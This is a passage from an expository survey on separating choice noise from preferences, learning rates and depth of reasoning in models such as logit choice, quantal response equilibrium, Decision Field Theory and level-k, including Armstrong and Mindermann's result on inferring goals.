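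Keffert and Schweizer (2024) argue in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that the criticism of noisy utility went too far. Moderately risk-averse people dislike a lottery more if risk is added to its best prize only, without changing the average. An extremely risk-averse person hardly minds, because she looks almost entirely at the worst prize, which is the same as before. If she then chooses nearly at random between the original lottery and the riskier one, the reason is that this pair is poorly suited to measuring her risk aversion, not that the model is flawed.

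The gamble against 5 dollars is not such a case. Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by how much money must be added to every prize of the worse lottery to make it as good as the better one. For the gamble, this amount is 1.60 dollars at r = 0.5, 2.77 at r = 1, 3.54 at r = 2 and 3.87 at r = 5. They propose adding the noise to these amounts, so that β is measured per dollar for everyone.

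They also estimated r separately for each of the 253 Danes, once with a common β and slip rate and once with individual ones. Under ordinary logit noise with a common β, all the estimates of r were compressed between −1 and 1, and for 164 people they differed by more than 0.2 from the estimates with individual coefficients. Giving each person their own β largely corrected the estimates, which then agreed with those from the other models. Individual coefficients can therefore improve estimates of risk attitude, but what they absorb in the process makes them a poor measure of rationality.

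Thirty-eight of the Danes never contradicted expected utility, so their choices place r within an interval but put no upper limit on β. Three others always took the safer lottery, and took the smaller amount when both were certain. The model fits them perfectly as extreme risk-lovers who always choose the option they value less. In a version that adds the noise to each lottery's cash equivalent, one participant's likelihood had a peak near r = 1 and a higher one at r = 3.23. The random parameter model and Keffert and Schweizer's own model both put him near 1.

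### Learning rate and β

In experiments on learning by trial and error, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to discover. A standard model gives each option a value V and updates it after each payoff:

new V = old V + α × (payoff − old V).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the person remembers only the latest payoff, and at a low α she averages over many past payoffs. She then chooses by the logit rule, using the current values as payoffs.

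Suppose two slot machines both start with a value of 0. Machine A pays 1 in every round and machine B pays nothing, and the participant sees both results whichever she chooses. After n rounds the value of A is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, so

log-odds of choosing A = β × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

After the first round, the log-odds are α × β, so the next choice can't separate α from β. Later choices can, because the log-odds level off at β, and α determines how soon. The table compares a slow learner who chooses reliably with a fast learner who chooses more noisily.

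| Rounds seen | Chance of choosing A, α = 0.2 and β = 5 | Chance of choosing A, α = 0.4 and β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 86% | 83% |
| 3 | 92% | 88% |
| 5 | 97% | 91% |
| 20 | 99% | 92% |

If the participant made five choices after seeing a payoff and then moved on to a new pair of machines, it would typically take more than 50 pairs before the data favoured the right learner by 20 to 1.

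Researchers check a design like this with a parameter-recovery study. They simulate participants with known values of α and β, estimate both from the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. For the two machines, the standard large-sample formula approximates the result of such a study. If a participant with α = 0.2 and β = 5 makes 500 choices, five with each of 100 pairs of machines, the errors in the estimates of log α and log β have a correlation of −0.99. The typical error in α is a factor of 1.8, so an estimate of 0.11 or 0.36 would be unremarkable, but the typical error in the product α × β is only about 15 per cent.

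Longer sequences help more than additional short ones. If the same total of 500 choices is spread over 25 pairs of machines, with 20 choices per pair, the correlation weakens to −0.84 and the typical error in α falls to a factor of about 1.4. The later choices show where the log-odds level off, and therefore how large β is.

A prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible, can help as much. If the researcher knows β to within about 20 per cent, the typical error in α in the short sequences falls from a factor of 1.8 to 1.3. She might take this prior from the other participants, as hierarchical estimation does. But errors in the prior carry over to the estimate of α. If this participant's β is half the value assumed in the prior, the estimate of α will be too low, because the data determine little besides the product of α and β.

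Response times could supply information that the choices lack. After five rounds, the slow learner picks machine A 97 per cent of the time, so one more choice of A adds very little information. If people decide faster when the values are further apart, response times would still show whether the gap was growing. To use response times, the researcher needs a model of how speed depends on the gap, and that model has parameters of its own.

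### Decision Field Theory

Some models describe the deliberation behind a single choice. In Decision Field Theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed in the early 1990s, a person's attention moves back and forth between the attributes of the options, such as the price and duration of a journey. At each step, she adds a new impression to her preferences and forgets part of the old ones. One parameter is the number of steps, t, and another is the memory decay, d, the share of the old preference lost at each step. A third, the sensitivity, determines how quickly competition between options fades as they become less similar.

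Researchers often estimate these parameters from final choices alone. Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022), in *Decision Field Theory*, show that this can fail. When the sensitivity is high, the options hardly compete, and the model becomes a form of probit, the rule with normally distributed errors. More steps increase the average lead of the better option, but they also add noise. The choice probabilities depend on the square of the lead divided by the variance of the noise, and t and d affect this ratio only through

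T = (2 − d) × (1 − (1 − d)ᵗ) ÷ (d × (1 + (1 − d)ᵗ)).

With perfect memory, T is the number of steps. A person who forgets nothing and deliberates for 3 steps therefore makes the same choices as one who loses 20 per cent at each step and takes 3.1 steps, or one who loses 40 per cent and takes 3.8. (The model allows fractions of a step.) T has much the same effect as β, since it determines how reliably the person picks the better option, but we cannot tell from her choices whether that reliability comes from a good memory or long deliberation.

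Szép and colleagues confirmed this with simulated choices, for which the likelihood was flat along a curve of combinations of t and d. They then examined a published model with an estimated decay of 0.18 and 112 steps. By the formula, perfect memory and about 10 steps would fit equally well, and the original estimates and two such substitutes gave the same predicted probabilities for almost the whole dataset. The problem is easy to miss because the high sensitivity comes out of the estimation and isn't set in advance. When it is high, the memory and time parameters lose their separate meanings.

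A researcher can restore identification by assuming that memory is perfect, that deliberation goes on indefinitely, or that the person started out leaning towards one option. Each assumption implies a different psychological explanation of the same choices. Szép and colleagues therefore also recommend collecting data on decision times and attention. If each step takes about the same known time, a person who decides after 10 steps will answer much sooner than one who needs 112.

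## What behaviour can show when the form of the errors is unknown

The methods described so far assume a shape for the distribution of people's errors, usually logistic or normal, and estimate only the size of the errors. Researchers mostly choose these shapes for convenience. Without such an assumption, behaviour reveals much less. Economists have shown this when people's payoffs are known, and reward-inference researchers have shown it when people's goals are also unknown.

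### Any pattern of play in one game fits some errors

Experimenters often find that a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) fits their data well. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much such a fit proves. They started from four premises:

- The researcher knows the payoffs of the game.
- Each player adds a disturbance to the expected payoff of every action and takes the action with the highest total.
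- Each disturbance averages zero.
- Players have correct beliefs about how often the others take each action.

Economists usually also assume that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so the disturbance to one action reveals nothing about the disturbance to another, and all of them follow the same distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if only one of these two properties is required, whichever it is, any pattern of play in which every action has some chance of being chosen is a QRE for suitable disturbances. This holds for every game with finitely many players and actions.

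The game of insisting and yielding shows how the construction works. If exactly one player yields, that player earns 2 and the other earns 6, and otherwise both earn nothing. Suppose players yield 90 per cent of the time. Insisting then earns 5.4 on average and yielding earns 0.2, so yielding is worse by 5.2. If both players have the same β and behave alike, a logit QRE has them yield between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, so no β fits. But suppose that each player judges insisting correctly, and that the disturbance to yielding is

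+6 with probability 0.9, and −54 with probability 0.1.

The disturbance is +6 with probability 0.9 and −54 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. When it is +6, yielding seems worth 6.2 and the player yields. When it is −54, she insists. She therefore yields 90 per cent of the time, as her opponent expects, and this is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

The same play also fits disturbances that share a distribution but are not independent. For example, the disturbance to insisting could be uniformly distributed between −30 and 30. The disturbance to yielding could be that number plus 6, minus 60 if the sum exceeds 30, which makes it uniform over the same range. The difference between the two disturbances is then +6 nine times out of ten and −54 otherwise, as before.

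Both constructions work because the difference between two disturbances can average zero and still be positive nine times out of ten. With more than two actions, we need a chain of disturbances. To get frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, we can give action 1 a very large positive disturbance half the time, and action 2 a smaller positive one 60 per cent of the time. The player takes action 1 when its disturbance is positive, action 2 when only action 2's is positive, and action 3 when both are negative.

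A good fit in a single game is therefore uninformative, however often people play it, unless we can restrict the disturbances beforehand. The proof also covers a person who chooses alone. If someone chooses tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time, and we know only that her disturbances average zero, we can't even infer that tea is worth more to her on average. Haile and colleagues concluded that a test of QRE needs further assumptions and is only as informative as those assumptions allow. They did not see their result as a criticism of QRE.

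### Assumptions that make a single game informative

One reply is that economists in practice assume i.i.d. errors, usually logit ones, and this limits the patterns of play the model allows. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit quantal response equilibria of a game generally lie on curves, so one probability determines all the others. In a game with three or more actions, this restriction can exclude most patterns of play.

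In smaller games it may exclude very little. With i.i.d. errors and two actions, a player takes the better action at least half the time. If players behave alike, between 25 and 50 per cent of them must therefore yield, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If more than half yielded, insisting would be better and most would insist, and if fewer than a quarter yielded, yielding would be better and most would yield. The logit rule can produce every figure in this range except exactly 25 per cent, which it approaches as β grows. So a good logit fit in this game shows only that players took the better action at least as often as the worse one.

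Haile and colleagues found a similar weakness in a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey had studied. One action is so poor that a logit QRE gives it almost no probability once β passes a threshold. The model then has one free parameter and only one probability left to match. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the full range of play that a model could fit in a given game before drawing conclusions from a good fit.

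The i.i.d. assumption may also be false. A bidder who overrates a bid of 100 will probably overrate a bid of 101, so the disturbances are not independent. Disturbances may also be larger for actions with larger payoffs.

In 2005, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey responded to an earlier draft of the impossibility result with a refinement called regular QRE. It places conditions directly on how choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs, without describing any disturbances:

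- Every action has a probability above zero.
- The probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- An action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same (responsiveness).
- Within a game, an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff (monotonicity).

A single game is enough to test monotonicity. Yielding 90 per cent of the time violates it, because yielding is the worse action. Monotonicity holds if the disturbances are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It fails for a person with a systematic bias towards a worse action, so assuming monotonicity rules out such a bias, which is one of the things we might want to learn about from behaviour.

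Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, connect regular QRE with the view that a person has fixed payoffs and responds to them imperfectly. In the original, structural version, each person instead takes the best action given her hidden payoffs. They report that some regular QREs have no structural counterpart. Haile and colleagues had objected that this claim rests on an unstated assumption that the payoff disturbances are the same in every game. If the disturbances may change from game to game, a structural model can match any behaviour that a regular one can.

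### Comparing related games

Haile and colleagues call the disturbances invariant if they stay the same when the payoffs change. If invariance holds, we can refute QRE without knowing how the disturbances are distributed. Suppose we lower the payoff for insisting successfully from 6 to 4, and players now yield 80 per cent of the time.

| Payoff for insisting successfully | Share who yield | Expected payoff of insisting | Expected payoff of yielding | Gap |
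|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Yielding now lowers a player's payoff by less, yet players yield less often. Each frequency fits some distribution of disturbances, but no single distribution fits both.

For games with more actions, Haile and colleagues rank the actions by the change in their expected payoffs from the first game to the second, from highest to lowest. Under invariance, the probability of the top action must not fall, and neither must the combined probability of the top two, the top three and so on.

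They also propose a test that removes actions instead of changing payoffs. Under QRE, removing one action cannot make any remaining action less likely if the other players' behaviour stays the same. The test therefore requires special games, such as those in which the other players' payoffs don't depend on that player's action. But observing a player with three actions, first with the full set and then with each pair, gives nine testable restrictions. The test assumes that the disturbances to the remaining actions stay the same when an action is removed, but allows them to change when payoffs do.

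Invariance may not hold, because people may take more care when more is at stake, or judge payoffs less precisely when they span a wide range, as in Wilcox's contextual utility. A violation could then mean that the errors changed between games, even if players in each game chose noisily and had correct beliefs.

### Laboratory tests of QRE

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the comparison across games into a statistical test. They arranged games in a cycle. For each step from one game to the next, they multiplied the change in each action's expected payoff by that action's probability in the earlier game, and added up the products. Under QRE with invariant errors, the total over the whole cycle cannot be positive, a property called cyclic monotonicity. In the two games of insisting and yielding above, the step from the first game to the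 second gives −0.04 and the step back gives 0.28, so the total is 0.24, which violates the condition.

They applied the test to 96 students in California who played up to four card-matching games with three actions each. Only the row player's payoffs differed between the games. With all the players pooled, they rejected QRE, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0, and all the violations came from row players. For individuals, they first assumed that each person expected opponents to play as she did in the opposite role, and rejected noisy best response at the 5 per cent level for 29 of the 96. When they used the opponents' actual choices instead, they rejected it for 7 people as row players and 16 as column players. The journal version, *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019), also reports a rejection for the pooled data but no rejection for more than half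 of the individuals.

Pooling assumes that everyone has the same distribution of errors, so differences between people may explain part of the pooled rejection. But the individual results are weak evidence in favour of noisy best response. On average, the observed frequencies violated 42 per cent of the inequalities, and each person played each game at most 20 times, which in most cases was too few to rule out chance as the cause. The individual tests also no longer test equilibrium, only whether one person responds sensibly to assumed beliefs about others.

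Melo and colleagues had to specify the utility of money, although their results hardly changed when they allowed for risk aversion. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, left both the utility of money and the shape of the errors unknown. They assumed only that more money is better and that each player's utility and errors stay the same across games. Their method holds a player's own payoffs fixed and changes only the opponent's. The opponent then plays differently, and this changes the value of the player's actions:

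gap in expected utility = a + b × probability that the opponent takes a given action,

where a and b depend only on the player's own payoffs. As the opponent's probability moves, the gap moves along a straight line. The player's choice frequencies along this line trace out the distribution of the errors, apart from its location and scale. A different set of own payoffs gives a different line and a second tracing. If QRE holds, both tracings must produce the same distribution. Games that swap the payoffs of two actions also reveal whether the errors are centred on zero. The scale of utility still needs a convention.

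One hundred participants in Vienna each played 200 rounds of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Two payoffs changed from round to round. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested whether each participant responded noisily to the other side's actual play. Assuming logit errors and utility equal to money, they rejected this hypothesis for 70 per cent of participants. The share fell to about half when they relaxed one assumption and to 30 per cent when they relaxed both.

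A more flexible model is harder to reject, but the flexible model of errors also predicted best for participants whose data were not used to fit it. Assuming the wrong shape for the errors can also cause false rejections. In simulations with skewed errors and 2,000 choices per role, a test that assumed logit errors rejected a true QRE every time, while the flexible test did so 8 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent. With 200 choices, as in the individual tests, the flexible test wrongly rejected QRE for 8 to 13 per cent of simulated players, so some of the 30 per cent may be false rejections. For the population as a whole, the tests rejected QRE under every specification, although the flexible versions captured more than 90 per cent of the predictable variation in choices.

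Small and very large estimated errors were more common than in a logistic distribution, and moderate ones were rarer. Participants also overrated the action at the top of the screen by about 3 euros. With a bias of this size, a person will usually take the top action even when it is worth 2 euros less than the other action, which violates the monotonicity condition of regular QRE.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

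Economists who test QRE know at least how much money each player receives, but in reward inference the observer has to find out what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. All the person's skill, biases and mistakes are part of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so that limited data is not part of the problem.

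They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand will take the money. She may want to win, and think from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the winning cards. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals.

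The general result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy whatever the person wants. Three extreme explanations fit every possible person:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and she is perfectly rational.
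- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate. Any more sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which both the reward and the planner's response to it are reversed. The same reversal appeared in the crowdsourcing model, where the data could not show whether most workers were honest or adversaries. Testing Alice with new games or cash offers would not help, because the policy already includes what she would do in those situations.

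A helper who doesn't know the true reward can do a lot of harm. This harm can be measured as regret, which is the value of the best plan minus the value of the chosen plan, both under the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Tom Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted reward signals. The bound is that, for every plan, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

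To see why, let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose plan W has this regret under reward R. Take any plan P. If P falls short of the best plan under R by at least M/2, the bound holds. Otherwise, P beats W by more than M/2 under R. If the true reward is the negative of R, W beats P by the same margin, so the regret of P is more than M/2. This is a worst-case bound, so it does not show how likely such a reward is.

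### Whether simplicity singles out the right explanation

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument against a preference for simple explanations has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
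2. A short program can build each of the degenerate pairs from the policy. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more than the policy, because it specifies how far each action departs from what the person really wants. People's judgements about this vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions.
4. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair takes only a few extra symbols, so the person's true goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

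The third step is a conjecture with supporting arguments but no proof. The other steps show only that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, not that sensible pairs are further away. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex does not help much either, because we could use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

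Complexity also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign add at most a small constant to the length of a program. But even a small constant can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Two explanations of comparable complexity under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition can therefore have very different prior probabilities. Their result does not show which of the two the prior would favour, so whether we inferred a person's goals or the opposite would depend on arbitrary details of the language.

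### Normative assumptions

The impossibility result depends most on the premise that the planner could be any function. If we allow only planners that follow the logit rule with β above zero, we can recover the ratios of a person's payoff gaps from her choices. This restriction also rules out all three degenerate explanations, except where a person's behaviour looks random or perfectly consistent. But we cannot justify the restriction from the data, and people's systematic biases show that it is not strictly true.

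Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions. These assumptions include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot deduce them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, people must already share some normative assumptions.

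Inspecting Alice's reasoning or asking her what she wants would still require assumptions. If we could inspect her reasoning and found that she calculated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch this approach with two short programs for playing the hand. This inference works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and a human brain has no labels. If we asked Alice instead, her answer would also be behaviour, and to learn from it we would have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

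Some assumptions of this kind are weak. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Hoelzemann and colleagues left both utility and errors unknown, but they could still estimate both. They assumed that people prefer more money, weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and keep the same utility and errors from one game to the next. The table compares what is assumed to be known and what must stay the same for each result.

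| Result | What the researcher knows | What stays the same across situations | What behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haile and colleagues, one game | payoffs | nothing to compare | nothing, since any play fits |
| Melo and colleagues | payoffs | each player's errors | whether play contradicts QRE |
| Hoelzemann and colleagues | amounts of money | utility of money and errors | whether play contradicts QRE, and the shapes of utility and errors |
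| Armstrong and Mindermann | the whole policy | nothing | nothing about goals |

Observing a person in more situations helps only if something about them stays the same across those situations. The planner in the last row is formally a single function, but it can treat every situation differently, so even complete knowledge of the person's behaviour does not narrow down their goals.

### Response times

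Response times provide evidence about preferences that choice frequencies don't. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can reveal which option a person values more without any assumption about the shape of the errors. The method relies on the common finding that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other.

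In the game where 90 per cent yield, a researcher would infer from the frequencies that yielding is better, although it is worse by 5.2 on average. Nine times out of ten, yielding seems better by only 0.8, so the decision is close and should be slow. In the remaining cases, insisting seems better by 59.2, so the decision should be fast. A researcher who saw slow yielding and fast insisting would have reason to doubt that inference.

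Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. If the person has chosen A at least as often as B within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit, then A has at least as high an average value as B. Suppose someone chooses A in 70 of 100 trials. If 25 choices of A and 5 of B took less than a second, and A also leads at every other limit, we can infer that she values A at least as much as B. If instead 5 choices of A and 20 of B took less than a second, the condition fails and we can't draw a conclusion.

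The condition works because each time limit corresponds to some size of perceived gap. A choice of A within one second means that A seemed better by at least some amount z. If A leads at every time limit, then for every z, A seems better by at least z at least as often as B does. The average perceived gap is the sum of these differences in frequency over all values of z, so it cannot favour B. The argument assumes only that larger gaps lead to faster choices and that the relation between gap and speed is the same for both options.

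This assumption is much weaker than assuming a logistic distribution, but it still requires the errors to average zero. If a person always overrates the option at the top of the screen, as the participants in Vienna tended to do, response times will reflect the inflated value. Experimenters can deal with this by varying the positions. The relation between speed and value could also differ between options, for instance if a person takes a familiar brand out of habit before comparing it with anything else. Someone who always picked the option she valued less, and did so faster when the difference was larger, would produce the same choices and response times as someone with the opposite tastes who chose well. We still need a normative assumption to rule her out.

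## Why choice noise and depth of reasoning are hard to separate

Even if we know every payoff in a game and know that players' errors follow the logit rule, we still don't know what each player expects the others to do. How much better one option looks to a player than another depends on those expectations, and assigning her a level of reasoning means assuming what they are. When her choices differ from our predictions, we can often fit them by changing either our estimate of β or our estimate of her level.

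### Three small games

A row player chooses between A and B while a column player chooses between L and R. L is the column player's dominant action, which means it gives her a higher payoff than R whatever the row player does. B always gives the row player 0. The table shows the row player's payoff from A in three versions of the game.

| Game | A against L | A against R | A's expected payoff, level 1 | A's expected payoff, level 2 | Level 1, β = 0.1, chooses A | Level 2, β = 0.2, chooses A |
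|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 60% | 83% |
| 3 | −6 | 10 | 2 | −6 | 55% | 23% |

A level-1 row player expects the column player to choose at random, so she averages A's two payoffs. A level-2 row player expects a level-1 column player, who chooses the dominant action L, so she considers only A's payoff against L.

In game 1, β times the payoff gap is 1 for both players, so they choose A equally often and no number of plays would show us which player is which. We can tell them apart in game 2. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that a player is at level 2 by about 1.4, and each choice of B multiplies the odds that the player is at level 1 by about 2.4. In 20 plays, the level-1 player will typically choose A 12 times and the level-2 player 17 times. Either result gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the player's true level.

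This calculation assumes we already know the two candidate values of β. If we don't, game 2 is as useless by itself as game 1, because a 60 per cent share of A also fits a level-2 player with β = 0.05. We then need both games, and many more plays. It typically takes about 30 plays of each game to reach odds of 20 to 1 for this level-2 player, and nearly 70 of each for the level-1 player. If we replace game 2 with game 3, about 15 plays of each game are enough for the level-2 player and about 33 for the level-1 player, because players at the two levels prefer different actions in game 3.

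These comparisons don't depend much on the logit rule. From game 1 to game 2, the advantage of A falls from 10 to 4 for a level-1 player and rises from 5 to 8 for a level-2 player. As long as each player's errors follow the same distribution in both games, the level-1 player should choose A less often in game 2 and the level-2 player more often. If the advantage instead fell for both, from 10 to 4 at level 1 and from 5 to 3 at level 2, both players should choose A less often in game 2. We could then tell them apart only by the size of the drop, and we would have to rely on the logit rule to interpret it.

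### When two levels predict the same choices

The general rule follows from the log-odds, which equal β times the payoff gap. Write down the payoff gaps that each level sees in all the games we observe. For the three games above, the lists are

level 1: (10, 4, 2)

level 2: (5, 8, −6).

A level-1 player with coefficient β₁ and a level-2 player with coefficient β₂ choose each action with the same probability if β₁ times each gap in the level-1 list equals β₂ times the matching gap in the level-2 list. If one list is a positive multiple of the other, every β₁ has a matching β₂, and no amount of observed play can distinguish the levels. If neither list is a positive multiple of the other, no pair of positive coefficients gives the same probabilities in every game.

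With a single game and two actions, each list has only one entry, so two levels can't be separated whenever the same action is better at both. Playing the same game for higher stakes doesn't separate them. If we double the payoffs of game 1 and observe both versions, the lists are (10, 20) and (5, 10), and the first is still twice the second.

A game with new payoffs may also be equivalent to an old one. Suppose A pays 12 against L and 25 against R, while B pays 7 against L and 10 against R. A's advantage over B is 5 against L and 15 against R, as in game 1, so the game adds no new information.

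A single game with three actions can be enough to separate choice noise from depth of reasoning, because it has two payoff gaps. Suppose the row player chooses between action A from game 1, action A from game 2 and a payoff of 0. The level-1 player with β = 0.1 picks them 52, 29 and 19 per cent of the time, and the level-2 player with β = 0.2 picks them 31, 57 and 12 per cent of the time. No positive β would make a level-1 player choose the second action most often.

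None of these games can separate level 2 from level 3. Everyone at level 2 or above expects the column player to take her dominant action, so they all see the same gaps.

### Too much noise and too little

Even when the gaps are not proportional, the levels' predicted choices converge as β falls towards zero. If we divide both coefficients in the example by ten, the level-1 player chooses A 51 per cent of the time in game 2, and the level-2 player 54 per cent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 then takes about 1,700 plays instead of 20.

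Noise can also make beliefs similar across levels. A level-1 player expects level-0 players to choose at random, and a level-2 player who knows that level-1 players are very noisy expects almost the same of them. So when everyone is very noisy and knows it, players at higher levels have nearly the same beliefs as level-1 players, and they also choose nearly at random.

At the other extreme, players make too few errors for us to tell the levels apart. With β = 1, both levels choose A at least 98 per cent of the time in games 1 and 2, so a long run of A fits either level. Only a game in which the levels prefer different actions is then informative. In game 3, for example, one choice of A gives odds of about 350 to 1 in favour of level 1.

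If a level-k model has no parameter for noise, noise in people's choices affects the estimated level of reasoning. Evans and Prokopenko fitted such a model to an experiment in which players decided whether to enter a market, and the best fit was level 0, where players enter or stay out with equal probability. At any higher level, the model predicts that everyone enters when the market's capacity is above some threshold and nobody enters below it. Real players entered more often as capacity rose, but gradually. Random choice fit this pattern better than a sudden switch did, so the model classified players who clearly responded to capacity as not reasoning at all.

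In Evans and Prokopenko's model, the Quantal Hierarchy, noise and depth are parts of a single process. The player starts with a coefficient β, and each further step of reasoning about the others multiplies it by a number γ between 0 and 1. Her reasoning ends when the coefficient is so small that payoffs no longer matter. If, for example, this happens below 0.1, a player with β = 8 and γ = 0.25 has coefficients of 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.125, and a player with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 has coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Both reason for four steps, although the first makes far fewer errors in her own choice. In the market experiment, play moved towards equilibrium over the rounds, and Evans and Prokopenko describe this learning as a rise in β, in γ or in both.

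### What players expect of the others

So far the level-1 player has expected a random opponent and the level-2 player a perfectly reliable one. Both are assumptions. Let b be the probability that the row player attaches to L. The expected payoff of A is then 15 − 10b in game 1, 8b in game 2 and 10 − 16b in game 3. If we observe enough of games 1 and 2, we can work out both β and b. The level is an interpretation of b, and there may be several. A player with b = 0.8 might be any of these:

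- a level-1 player who expects level-0 opponents to favour L, perhaps because its label catches the eye
- a level-2 player who expects level-1 opponents to aim for L but slip one time in five
- a player in the cognitive hierarchy model who expects 60 per cent of opponents to take L and the other 40 per cent to choose at random.

In quantal level-k, level-2 players can attribute any β to level 1. If that β is zero, a level-2 player expects opponents to choose at random and so behaves exactly like a level-1 player. Level 1 is therefore a special case of level 2, so a player's choices can rule out level 1 but never level 2.

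Changing the column player's stakes would help separate noise from a mixture of types. If the row player expects logit errors and thinks the column player chooses L 80 per cent of the time, doubling the column player's payoffs should raise his estimate to 94 per cent. If he expects a mixture of perfect level-1 players and random ones, his estimate should stay at 80 per cent. A researcher could also ask players what they expect.

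### Estimates from ten experiments

Wright and Leyton-Brown examined how well real data determine these parameters. They combined ten published datasets, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, and converted all payoffs to US cents so that β would have the same unit throughout. For quantal level-k, they computed the posterior distribution, which shows how probable each combination of parameter values is given the data. The model's five parameters are the shares of level-1 and level-2 players and its three coefficients.

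Estimates varied across the individual datasets, which had between 400 and 2,992 choices each, and some datasets determined the parameters much more precisely than others. The pooled data determined all five parameters precisely. The median estimate of β was 0.16 for level 1 and 0.56 for level 2, for each cent of payoff, but level-2 players acted as if level 1 had a β of only 0.05.

One possible reason is that thinking two steps ahead is tiring, so people predict others badly. Stahl and Wilson instead read the low β as a stand-in for level-0 opponents. The pooled estimates put 32 per cent of players at level 0 and 42 per cent at level 1. Someone who knew these shares but ignored level-2 players would expect 43 per cent of opponents to choose at random. The table compares how often such a person would expect opponents to take the better of two actions with the frequency implied by the low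 β.

| Opponent's payoff gap | Actual level-1 players (β = 0.16) | What level 2 expects (β = 0.05) | True mixture of levels 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| 20 cents | 96% | 73% | 76% |
| 40 cents | 99.8% | 88% | 78% |

At a gap of 20 cents, the low β closely matches the mixture. The match is worse at 40 cents, because the logit error rate falls toward zero as the gap grows, while level-0 players still choose at random.

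Wright and Leyton-Brown tested the idea by building variants of the model and comparing how well they predicted choices in games not used to fit them. If the low β only stands in for level-0 opponents, letting players be wrong about others' noise should stop helping once players have cognitive hierarchy beliefs, which allow for all the lower levels. Among models with levels 0 to 2 and a separate β for each level, letting players be wrong about others' noise made the new choices about 10^5.3 times as likely under level-k beliefs, but only about ten times as likely under cognitive hierarchy beliefs. In the three other pairs of models that allow the comparison, the gain fell from 10^3.1 to 10^2.8, from 10^3.6 to 10^1.7 and from 10^6.4 to 10^2.7. These figures are rough, since the scores behind them vary by up to a factor of 10^1.8 in either direction. But the gain shrank in all four comparisons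 and never vanished, so level-0 opponents seem to explain only part of the low β.

The recommended variant has cognitive hierarchy beliefs, the same β for every player, accurate beliefs about noise and a Poisson distribution of levels. It has only two parameters, yet it predicted new games better than the five-parameter model. Its median β was 0.20 and its average number of steps was 1.12. The original cognitive hierarchy model, in which thinking players never err, gave an average of only 0.70 to 0.76 steps on the same data. In that model, every unexpected choice has to come from a level-0 player, so nearly half the population is placed at level 0. That share falls to a third when the other players can make errors too.

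### Why a narrow estimate can still mislead

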